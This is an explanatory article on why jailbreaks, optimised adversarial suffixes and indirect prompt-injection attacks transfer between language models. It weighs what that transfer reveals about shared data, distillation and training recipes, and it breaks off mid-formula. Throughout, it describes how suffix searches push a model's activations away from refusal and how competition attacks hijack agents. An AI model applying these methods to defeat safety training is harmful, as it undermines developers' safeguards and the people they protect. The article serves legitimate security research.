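# What the transfer of attacks, probes and prompts between AI models reveals about shared training

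## What transfer between models is and what could explain it

Large language models are programs that continue text, and the assistants that companies sell are language models with further training. An input that draws some behaviour out of one model often draws it out of another, even when a different company built the second one. Researchers call this transfer. The term also applies when a probe or a direction found or built on one model works on another (probes and directions are tools for looking inside a model, explained below). An elicitation strategy is anything that draws a behaviour or an ability out of a model, from an ordinary question to a string of characters that a computer search has optimised. Researchers develop a strategy on the source model and then try it on the target model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to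 refuse.

Transfer between chatbots became widely known in July 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The researchers optimised suffixes, which are strings added to the end of a forbidden request, on two sizes of an open model called Vicuna. The suffixes also worked on the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which came from three competing companies.

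*What Universal Automated Adversarial LLM Attacks Tell Us*, an essay by the GDELT Project, which monitors news media worldwide, accepts that the companies' web data probably overlap but concludes that "silent cross-training, mirroring and silent sharing" also "likely explains a lot" of the weaknesses that rival models share. On this reading, competitors train on one another's models, and an attack that works on all of them is evidence that they do. The essay is undated, but it places the suffix paper in the previous week, as did Mah (2023), in *New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*, on 2 August, so it dates from about the start of August 2023. It also says that the suffixes came from a single open model, when they came from two. The strong form of the essay's claim is the one to test, and testing it requires some knowledge of how models are made, because each stage can make two models alike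 in a different way.

### From raw text to assistant

Every model has a tokeniser, a fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each a number. The model takes in a sequence of these numbers and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. How it computes these probabilities depends on its architecture (the kind, size and arrangement of its layers) and its weights (the millions or billions of numbers inside those layers that training adjusts). Two models split a string of odd characters into the same tokens if they have the same tokeniser, but may split it very differently if they don't.

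In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and adjusts them over an enormous body of text, so that the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model continues text but has no settled habit of answering or declining questions. Post-training adds this habit. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well on some test. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

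*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates the stages on a small scale. Chang and colleagues took base models with a billion weights from a public collection covering 25 data recipes, each a body of text together with the choices made in filtering and mixing it. Each recipe has three pretraining runs on 100 billion tokens that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data. Every base model received the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that included examples of refusing harmful requests, then a form of preference optimisation. Chang and colleagues did this twice per base model, with the examples in a different order, and so had 150 models and knew exactly how they were related. Two models from different pretraining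 runs are separately trained only in the sense that they started from different weights, and they may still share data, recipe or both.

A model can also learn from another through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. Distillation contamination occurs when one model's outputs end up in another's training data, whether someone put them there or a web crawler picked them up. A model's provenance is its descent from other models, through either copied weights or training on outputs.

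For any input, a model's layers compute long lists of numbers called activations, and the resulting vector is the model's representation of that input. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector is a direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to the activations. Each model has its own coordinates, so to compare two models' representations, researchers typically feed both the same inputs, find the rotation that best aligns one set of vectors with the other, and score how well they match. This score is called the models' representational similarity.

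### Measuring transfer

The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which people attacked AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents had to read, such as emails or code. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a judge model found that the agent's final reply showed no sign of the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

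To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them on all the models. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for the open model Qwen3 VL. These rates were higher than in the original attempts because the second set contained only attacks that had already worked on some model. A success rate from original attempts in one paper therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a transfer rate in another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about attacks and model safety rest on such "apples-to-oranges" comparisons or on measurements of low validity.

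Errors by an automatic judge can also inflate the measured agreement between models. The judge that Chang and colleagues used missed many refusals. Based on its labels, their models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts 53% of the time on average, but an audit lowered that figure to about 28%. If two models give nearly identical replies, the judge will make the same mistake on both, and the mistake will count as agreement. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 replies by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. The most closely related models still agreed more than the others. The difference in correlation was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels.

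The word "universal" can also be misleading. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Here "universal" means that a technique works across many categories of harmful request on one system. The finding would hold even if each system required a different technique and none of them transferred.

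Transfer results are most informative in a table with source models down the side and target models along the top. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) published an early one for image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. For each network, they computed tiny distortions of test pictures that made it misread all of them, then tested the other networks on the distorted pictures.

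| Distortion made for | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B (first half, other layer sizes) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C (second half, same layer sizes as A) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

As the bottom row shows, the networks misread about 2% of test pictures anyway, so the 5.9% in the top right corner is a modest but real effect between networks that share no training pictures. The 26.2% beside it suggests that shared data help a good deal. In the first column, however, A was fooled slightly more often by C's pictures than by B's, although B had the same training data as A and C did not. Layer sizes or chance may explain this, but three networks are too few to tell. Transfer also depends on the strength of the attack. When Szegedy and colleagues scaled the distortions up by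 roughly half, transfer from A to C rose from 5.9% to 43% with the same two networks, while noise of the new size still caused under 3% errors.

### Eight ways for two models to fail alike

The simplest explanation is copied weights. If one company starts from another's base model, or two start from the same one, the new models inherit the weights that particular training run produced. In the 150-model experiment, Chang and colleagues gave each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, twenty times each, and correlated the models' non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for sampling noise. Two models built on the same base model correlated at 0.984, compared with 0.811 for two models from separate runs on the same data. The starting seed does not explain the difference. When the researchers pretrained one base model twice more from its own seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with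 the original's and with each other.

Deliberate distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's behaviour without copying the teacher's weights. Developers often disclose this. *Enhancing Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as a distilled variant of DeepSeek-R1 on the architecture of Qwen-32B, as its name indicates. Such a student should resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models of the teacher's generation. It should also resemble the model it started from, so a single system can be related to both.

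A developer can train a model on another model's outputs without meaning to. According to the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek pretrained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The appendix says the base model may therefore have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. This case complicates the GDELT claim. DeepSeek's model did train on outputs from OpenAI's models, but nothing in the account amounts to mirroring a competitor, and any company that crawled the web in those years would have collected similar pages.

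Shared datasets need no model-written text at all. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to a scanning error that joined words from two columns of a 1950s journal, and to a later mistranslation from Farsi. They gave models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, and the error persists in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5. From what is public about the training sets, they name Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as the most likely source. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* puts the archive's share of GPT-3's training tokens at over 80%. So two competitors' models can have the same bizarre error because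 both companies downloaded the same pages. (Later models could also have met the phrase in text that earlier models wrote. The completion test can't exclude that.)

Similar training recipes are harder to identify because companies publish little about post-training. In the agent competition, 63 attacks with nearly identical wording succeeded across nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in something the big models have in common, such as training to follow instructions, but they caution that participants could watch an attack succeed on one model and adapt it for the next. The suspected weakness could arise without any exchange of model outputs, since every developer wants an assistant that follows instructions and methods for training one have been public for years.

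It is hard to vary a model's architecture or tokeniser without changing other things too. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes probes that use signals from single tokens to detect a kind of attack that makes a model leak text from its context. The researchers trained a probe on one model and applied it unchanged to others from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Within a family, it separated attacks from harmless cases well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across families, the results varied from pair to pair. Models in a family usually share a tokeniser and much of their design, which may well be why the probe transferred. They usually share training data too, so the result has at least two possible explanations.

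Two models may also converge because the task, or the world, has a structure that any good learner will find. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this for image classifiers. It hypothesised that networks trained on different subsets of a dataset learn roughly the same weights as a simple linear classifier would, because learning algorithms generalise. A picture that fools one network therefore fools the others, often into the same wrong answer. The hypothesis was meant to explain a significant proportion of shared mistakes, but not all of them.

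The evidence for language models is newer. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the step from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, points the same way in two models after a single rotation aligns them. Agreement between language models averaged 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Agreement between untrained networks was near zero, which rules out architecture as the cause but not shared text. Language models and vision models agreed less, at 0.49, and shared text could have contributed even there, because some of the vision models had learned from captions.

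Last, an attack may transfer because it is very strong. In the competition, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the weaker models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and never on Opus 4.5. Together, these results suggest that an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model is often strong enough to beat the others, so the high transfer from Opus 4.5 doesn't by itself show that the other models were trained on Claude.

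But attacks that work on everything look rarer among current models than they did in 2023. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a July 2026 test of the same automated attacks on four leading models. The testers counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They found one that covered every domain on Grok 4.5 for $58. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where they estimate that finding one would cost over $14,000.

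### Transfer as a comparison of likelihoods

Since all eight explanations predict some transfer, observing it can't by itself establish any one of them. What counts is how much more probable the observation is under one explanation than under its rivals. Let S be the hypothesis that two developers share a certain practice, for instance training on each other's outputs, and let T be the observation that some attack transfers between their models. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of S once T is known:

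P(S | T) = P(T | S) × P(S) / [P(T | S) × P(S) + P(T | not S) × P(not S)]

The arithmetic is easier with odds than with probabilities. The odds on S after observing T equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio P(T | S) / P(T | not S).

As an invented example, suppose the probability that two developers share a training practice is 0.3 before anyone tests an attack. An ordinary jailbreak would transfer between their models with probability 0.8 if they share the practice and 0.4 if they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If the jailbreak transfers, the probability that they share the practice rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46. Now suppose instead that both models give the same meaningless reply to the same meaningless input, which would happen with probability 0.5 if the developers share the practice and 0.01 if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 50, and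 the probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.96. The matching reply is much stronger evidence than the jailbreak, even though it was less likely to transfer with the practice in place, because it would rarely happen without it.

In the limiting case, an attack works on every model. It then transfers with probability 1 whether or not the practice exists, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a prior probability of 0.3 stays at 0.3. Such an attack may be alarming for security, but it cannot distinguish related models from unrelated ones.

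The result depends heavily on the small number in the denominator, which is also the easiest one to get wrong. "Not S" covers all seven other explanations, and if any of them makes the odd reply reasonably common, the case for S becomes much weaker. Changing 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the invented probability from 0.96 to 0.68. The claim that the reply is rare also needs evidence. If a researcher checks 100 independent pairs of unrelated models and finds no match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% limit, which would make the probability 0.88.

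Several attacks of the same kind provide less evidence than the same number of independent attacks. Five independent jailbreaks with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 32, enough to raise a probability of 0.3 to 0.93. Five suffixes from one search on one source model are not independent. If the first transfers because both developers used the same web archive, the other four probably transfer for that reason too.

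The 150-model experiment provides measured rates to replace the invented ones. Chang and colleagues took prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten and checked how often they were equally reliable on a second. This happened in 75.0% of cases when the two models were built on the same base model, 60.9% when they came from separate runs on the same data, and 58.7% when they came from runs on different data. The likelihood ratio for a shared base model, compared with no shared run or data, is therefore about 1.3, so one such success would raise a prior of 0.3 to 0.35. For shared data the ratio is 1.04, which would raise the same prior to 0.31. A single transferred jailbreak is close to worthless as evidence that two models are related, even when they share a base model.

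Researchers can measure how much agreement arises without a link by comparing the pair under test with control models, which they believe to be unrelated to it. The useful quantity is how far the pair's agreement exceeds that level. In the same experiment, the weaknesses of models from different runs on different data had an average correlation of 0.779, which on its own would look like strong evidence of common origin. All the models refused the plainest harmful requests and gave way to the strongest attack templates, so any two of them were bound to agree to a fair extent. Some scores are even less informative. One measure that Shang and colleagues computed came out between 0.87 and 0.96, and it was just as high for untrained networks with random weights.

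Chang and colleagues also found that the resemblance between related models was easier to see after they removed part of what all the models had in common. They used 1,212 of their prompts, each of which wraps one of 300 requests in one of 91 attack templates. For every model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. This left each model's own reaction to specific combinations of template and request. The gap between copies and separate runs of the same data grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on this remainder.

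Matching a model's profile of weaknesses against those of all 75 pretraining runs identified the run it came from every time, and a random 50 prompts were enough in 98% of trials. The same method was much worse at identifying training data. For models from runs with no reference profile, it picked the right one of 25 data recipes for 24 models out of 50, where guessing would get two. So in these models, a strong excess in jailbreak agreement suggests copied weights but is rather weak evidence of shared data. It is unknown whether that holds for models hundreds of times larger with different post-training. The experiment also didn't include distillation, so it provides no rate for that practice, which is the one the GDELT essay refers to.

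What excess transfer between two models shows depends on the control models used for comparison. Controls with a different tokeniser, older web data and no instruction training would make any two modern chatbots look closely related. To isolate the effect of cross-training, the controls would have to resemble the tested models in every other respect, and outsiders seldom know enough about commercial models to choose such controls.

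By this standard, the suffix attacks give the GDELT Project little support. Its essay doesn't report how often such suffixes work on models that certainly did not train on a competitor's outputs, so the likelihood ratio could be close to 1. The essay has better evidence from machine translation. It reports that highly unusual mistranslations in one company's system would often appear in its competitors' systems, and that when one company corrected a very rare phrase, the others would typically do the same soon after. Shared errors this rare can have a likelihood ratio of 50, although "vegetative electron microscopy" shows that a common web archive can spread them too. A shared archive is a weaker explanation for the order of the corrections, because a correction that appears in one product weeks before the others can't have come from pages that all the companies had already crawled. However,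 the essay gives no counts, dates or examples of such corrections.

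## Adversarial suffixes that carried over to commercial chatbots

The suffixes published in July 2023 worked far better on some commercial chatbots than on others, and those differences reveal more about shared training than the transfer itself does. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues could search for suffixes only on open models, because the search needs a model's weights. The search altered a suffix until the source model was likely to begin its reply by agreeing instead of refusing. They found two suffixes using Vicuna alone and a third using Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests not used in the search and sent them to five commercial models.

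| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request with a simple handwritten addition | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

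The bottom row uses the most lenient measure, which counts a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a fourth that combined them did.

### The Vicuna explanation

Zou and colleagues noticed that the attacks worked most often on the GPT models. They suggested this may be because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it "in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT-3.5". Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks often transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Zou and colleagues proposed testing the explanation by making similar distilled versions of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on the originals improve.

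Even if this explanation is right, it gives little support to the GDELT Project's claim. The explanation requires only that Vicuna, the source model, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The suffixes could have worked as they did even if no company in the table had trained on a competitor's outputs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a broader form of the shared-data idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that adversarial pictures exploit real statistical patterns that mean nothing to people. They call a feature useful if it predicts the label. With the two labels coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is ρ-useful if the average of y × f(x) over all pictures x is at least ρ. The feature is non-robust if tiny, well-chosen changes to the pictures destroy this correlation. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes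 the two main findings. Networks trained only on adversarial pictures classified ordinary new pictures well, and networks trained on pictures with the non-robust features removed were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. On this account, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) restates, attacks transfer because an adversarial picture contains useful features of the wrong class, and any network that has learned those features will make the same mistake.

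On this account, two companies' chatbots could share a weakness because they trained on similar web text, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. Zou and colleagues cite the explanation and suspect that some transfer to Bard and Claude is normal among models with similar training data. (The analogy with pictures is limited, since image jailbreaks have mostly failed to transfer between chatbots that accept images.) Similar web text should make all the commercial models about equally vulnerable, whereas Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers should make the GPT models more vulnerable than the rest.

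### Rival explanations for the GPT results

The Vicuna suffixes succeeded about as often on the GPT models (34%) as on PaLM-2 (32%), but the two rates were measured differently. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give one fixed answer per input, while they drew eight answers from PaLM-2 and counted a success if any of them complied. PaLM-2's success rate per try could be anywhere from under 5%, if all requests were equally hard and the tries were independent, to 32%, if each request either always worked or never did. The published figures therefore don't show whether the GPT models were about as vulnerable as PaLM-2 or several times as vulnerable.

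The gap between Claude 1 and the GPT models in that row is weak evidence about whose outputs went into whose training, because a different mix of source models closed most of it. Claude 1 is at 2.6% in that row, but the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco reached 37.6% on it, more than the same suffix reached on GPT-4. Nothing known about Guanaco's training ties it to Claude, so the increase doesn't appear to come from a new link to the target. It may be partly luck, since this is only one suffix and results vary a good deal between searches, but the gap would still be weak evidence in that case.

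Weaker safety training would also explain much of the pattern. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests, while the Claude models and PaLM-2 complied with none. When attackers could try four suffixes, they succeeded on 47.9% of requests with Claude 1 but only 2.1% with Claude 2. It is hard to see how ChatGPT's influence on Vicuna could account for this difference between two Anthropic models. Zou and colleagues also report that Claude's chat interface, but not its API, seemed to filter requests before they reached the model. A filter lowers the success rate regardless of how the model was trained.

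The distillation test that Zou and colleagues proposed has been partly carried out. In their own paper, suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average across a set of commercial models, than suffixes from the other source models. *LoFT* (2023) reports that tuning source models on a target's answers improved transfer, but that tuning on Claude's answers worked better than tuning on GPT-3.5's even when the targets were GPT models. If transfer depended only on how closely source and target were related, GPT-3.5's answers should have helped more against GPT models. Claude's answers may have made the source models harder to break, so that the suffixes that broke them were stronger. A later experiment on open models used distillation to raise transfer, which confirms that it can matter, but the 2023 results don't isolate its effect.

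### Thirteen open models

Open models make a better test than commercial ones because nobody can quietly patch them or put a hidden filter in front of them. Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), repeated the suffix search on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco, produced three suffixes for each combination, and tested them on 13 open models. They measured how many percentage points a suffix added to the success rate, so that they would not credit the attack when a model would have complied anyway.

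Transfer was poor and inconsistent. The Vicuna suffixes had some effect on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. On the six models whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families), the average effect was close to zero. Two other methods of generating attacks produced similar results.

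The two studies also judged replies differently. Zou and colleagues' automatic check looked for stock refusal phrases, so it could count a useless reply as a success if it contained none. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that labels replies as harmful or harmless, and its labels agreed fairly well with their own on 256 replies. But when they repeated the original procedure, including the phrase check, they found similar rates to the 2023 paper on four open models. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They therefore attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of target models, not to the judge. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fits the Vicuna explanation, since Vicuna's data came from GPT-3.5. OpenAI could also have caused it by patching GPT-4 in the meantime, a possibility that Meade and colleagues raise for both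 models.

Even closely related models did not reliably share weaknesses. Suffixes developed on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and vice versa. This is weaker evidence against shared weaknesses than it seems, because even suffixes developed on the larger model itself raised the success rate there by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was very little success to transfer.

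### Recipes and data

The most useful experiment on shared training used a model that Meade and colleagues distilled themselves. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model with 7 billion weights on answers from Llama 2's chat version, which strongly resists suffixes. The student therefore shared its teacher's base model and had trained on its teacher's answers. It refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the teacher. But after 100 steps of the search, suffixes had raised the attack success rate by at least 40 percentage points on the student and by zero on the teacher.

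So a model can learn from another model's outputs when to refuse without learning to resist attacks. If a company trained its model on a competitor's answers, the model need not have the same strengths and weaknesses as the competitor's, so a mismatch would not rule out such training. If two chatbots fall to the same suffix, both may have learned to refuse from examples, without any training that made those refusals resistant to attack. This was common among open chatbots in 2023 and does not require shared data.

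Meade and colleagues found the same fragility in other models that had learned safety through fine-tuning alone, including two that they trained on published safety data. Their evidence that preference optimisation protects a model is incomplete, however. They also trained a small model with 1.3 billion weights twice on the same dataset, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with a form of preference optimisation, and both versions broke equally fast. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small. Companies that use preference optimisation also tend to use more data and to pay people to attack the model before release, and any of these could produce the resistance. The transferred suffixes also largely failed against OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference optimisation for safety. The comparison does show that post-training as a whole can outweigh both a common base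 model and training on the other model's answers.

### What a successful suffix does inside a model

A suffix that works looks like nonsense to people, so researchers have looked for its effect in the activations. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested every suffix on the requests for which it was not made. Their analysis relies on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests:

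v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less. The push of a suffix is the amount by which it moves a request's activation back along this direction. If a is the activation for the request alone and a′ the activation with the suffix attached, then

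push = a · v − a′ · v

The push away from refusal predicted success on all four models. When the researchers analyzed the push alone, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2, with Qwen 2.5 and Vicuna in between. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the one used to find the suffix explained less than 5% of the variation in success on any model. How strongly a request triggered refusal without the suffix also mattered, most of all on Vicuna. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction had a smaller effect, which was positive on some models and negative on others once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

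To test whether the push helps cause success rather than just correlating with it, Ball and colleagues changed the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. At the best setting, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, which is still only about 2%. They also rephrased requests to shift them along the refusal direction. The shift correlated with success in the expected direction, but weakly (−0.08 on Qwen 2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2).

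Most of this concerns transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, the better defended of the two, worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the push away from refusal again predicted which would succeed. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama to analyse. The study explains what a suffix has to achieve in the target model, but not why a suffix found using one company's model should push another company's model away from refusal. Shared data, similar training recipes and convergence all remain possible explanations.

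### Transfer within and across families

A more recent suffix test found a large difference between model families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took suffixes from a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and used them for prompt injection, the kind of hidden-instruction attack that participants tried in the agent competition. The suffixes succeeded 48% to 61% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself and 25% to 36% on the larger Qwen3-32B, but less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%. The commercial models presumably also had much more safety training than Qwen3, so the test can't separate the effect of model family from that of stronger defences. Still, the broad transfer seen in 2023 had largely disappeared.

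Models in the same "family" can be related in several ways, and one kind of relation does not imply another. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied inputs that make a model produce extremely long answers and so waste its owner's computing power. Inputs found on a version of Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned lost most of their effect on other Llama models but transferred strongly to models with the same fine-tuning data. This is some of the clearest evidence that shared post-training data can spread a weakness. However, DeepSeek's fine-tuning teaches models to reason at length, which makes endless reasoning easier to trigger, so the data may have passed on a general ability rather than a specific flaw.

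Competitions provide transfer data for many more pairs of source and target models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for further tests and tried attacks found on each model against the others. The paper reports that models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses and high rates of transfer between them. It also reports that attacks on robust models transferred widely, regardless of who had built the target. It doesn't separate the effect of a shared developer from that of robustness, and successive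 models from one developer are often about equally robust.

The effect of robustness is partly plain arithmetic. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) defines transfer as the share of tasks hijacked on the source model that are also hijacked on the target. Tasks on which GPT-5 failed transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, and to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a competitor's model, 90% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1 as the source, the average was 39.1%. Write A and B for the sets of tasks on which two models fail. The two transfer rates are then

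A to B: |A ∩ B| / |A|
B to A: |A ∩ B| / |B|

The transfer rates in the two directions have the same numerator, the number of shared failures, so they differ only because one model fails more often than the other. In an invented example, a robust model fails on 10 of 100 tasks, a weak one fails on 50, and 8 of those failures are shared. Transfer is 80% from the robust model to the weak one and 16% the other way. Two models with unrelated weaknesses would share about 5 failures, giving rates of 50% and 10%. Only the excess of 8 over 5 could be a sign that the models are related, and it can't be calculated from either percentage without the overall failure rates.

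The later agent competition, also run by Gray Swan, included a transfer test that allows a rough check on this point. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded on Opus 1% to 5% of the time. The difference could reflect a weakness shared within the Claude family, but attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 did not pass 10% on Opus, even though Haiku has the same developer and was nearly as hard to attack as Sonnet (1.3% of original attempts succeeded on Haiku, against 1.0% on Sonnet). Models from one developer can also differ a great deal in how easily they are attacked. The full set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Chance also affects these results, because the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and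 many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had first beaten.

Gray Swan has run further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so newer models have faced the same kind of test. Testing whether weaknesses carry over from one of a developer's models to the next would require controlling for the strength of each attack and the overall vulnerability of each target, much as Chang and colleagues did for their 150 small models. Neither competition paper does this. Their raw transfer tables suggest somewhat higher transfer within a developer's family in places, but the source model's robustness better predicts where an attack will also work.

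## Jailbreak transfer among twenty open models

Testing whether related models share weaknesses requires separating the strength of an attack from the similarity of the models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured both across 20 open models and then trained some of the models to become more alike. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), concludes that jailbreaks transfer because models represent text in similar ways, not just because their safety training is fragile. If so, the same jailbreak could work on two chatbots that share no safety data, as long as something else, such as distillation, has made their representations similar.

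The 20 models were seven versions of Llama 3, seven of Gemma and six of Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 70 billion weights. The attacks came from an existing benchmark that applies 33 strategies, including role-play, persuasion, ciphers and optimised suffixes, to each of 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 inputs. Every model received the same inputs, whereas attackers in the agent competitions could adapt an attack from one model to the next. The researchers drew ten replies per input from each model, about two million in all, and GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

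### Strength, success and transfer

Angell and colleagues summarised the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ for each input in two ways:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

Strength measures how reliably an input works on the source model, while success measures the worst that the target model does in ten tries. If nine replies score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is only 0.09 but the success is 0.9. The researchers counted an input as successful if its success score reached 0.5. For nearly one input in five, the ten replies included both a 0 and a 1, so a test with one reply per input could have given either result. In a recorded talk on the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten samples are "nowhere near enough" to catch rare failures.

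The transfer score for a source and a target model is the probability that a random input that succeeded on the target had a higher strength on the source than a random input that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers computed it for all 380 ordered pairs and averaged the two directions, giving 190 scores. Because the score depends on how the inputs rank rather than how many succeed, it doesn't automatically rise when the target is easy to jailbreak, as a raw transfer rate does. But two unrelated models can still score well above 0.5 if the same strategies are strong against both.

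### Comparing models by their nearest neighbours

Angell and colleagues took their measure of representational similarity from earlier work on whether models converge. It requires no rotation to align the two models. For each prompt in a large set, they found the k other prompts whose representations were closest to it in one model, did the same in the other model, and checked how often the neighbours agreed. If G is the set of links from every prompt to its k nearest neighbours in one model, and G′ is the corresponding set in the other, the mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity is

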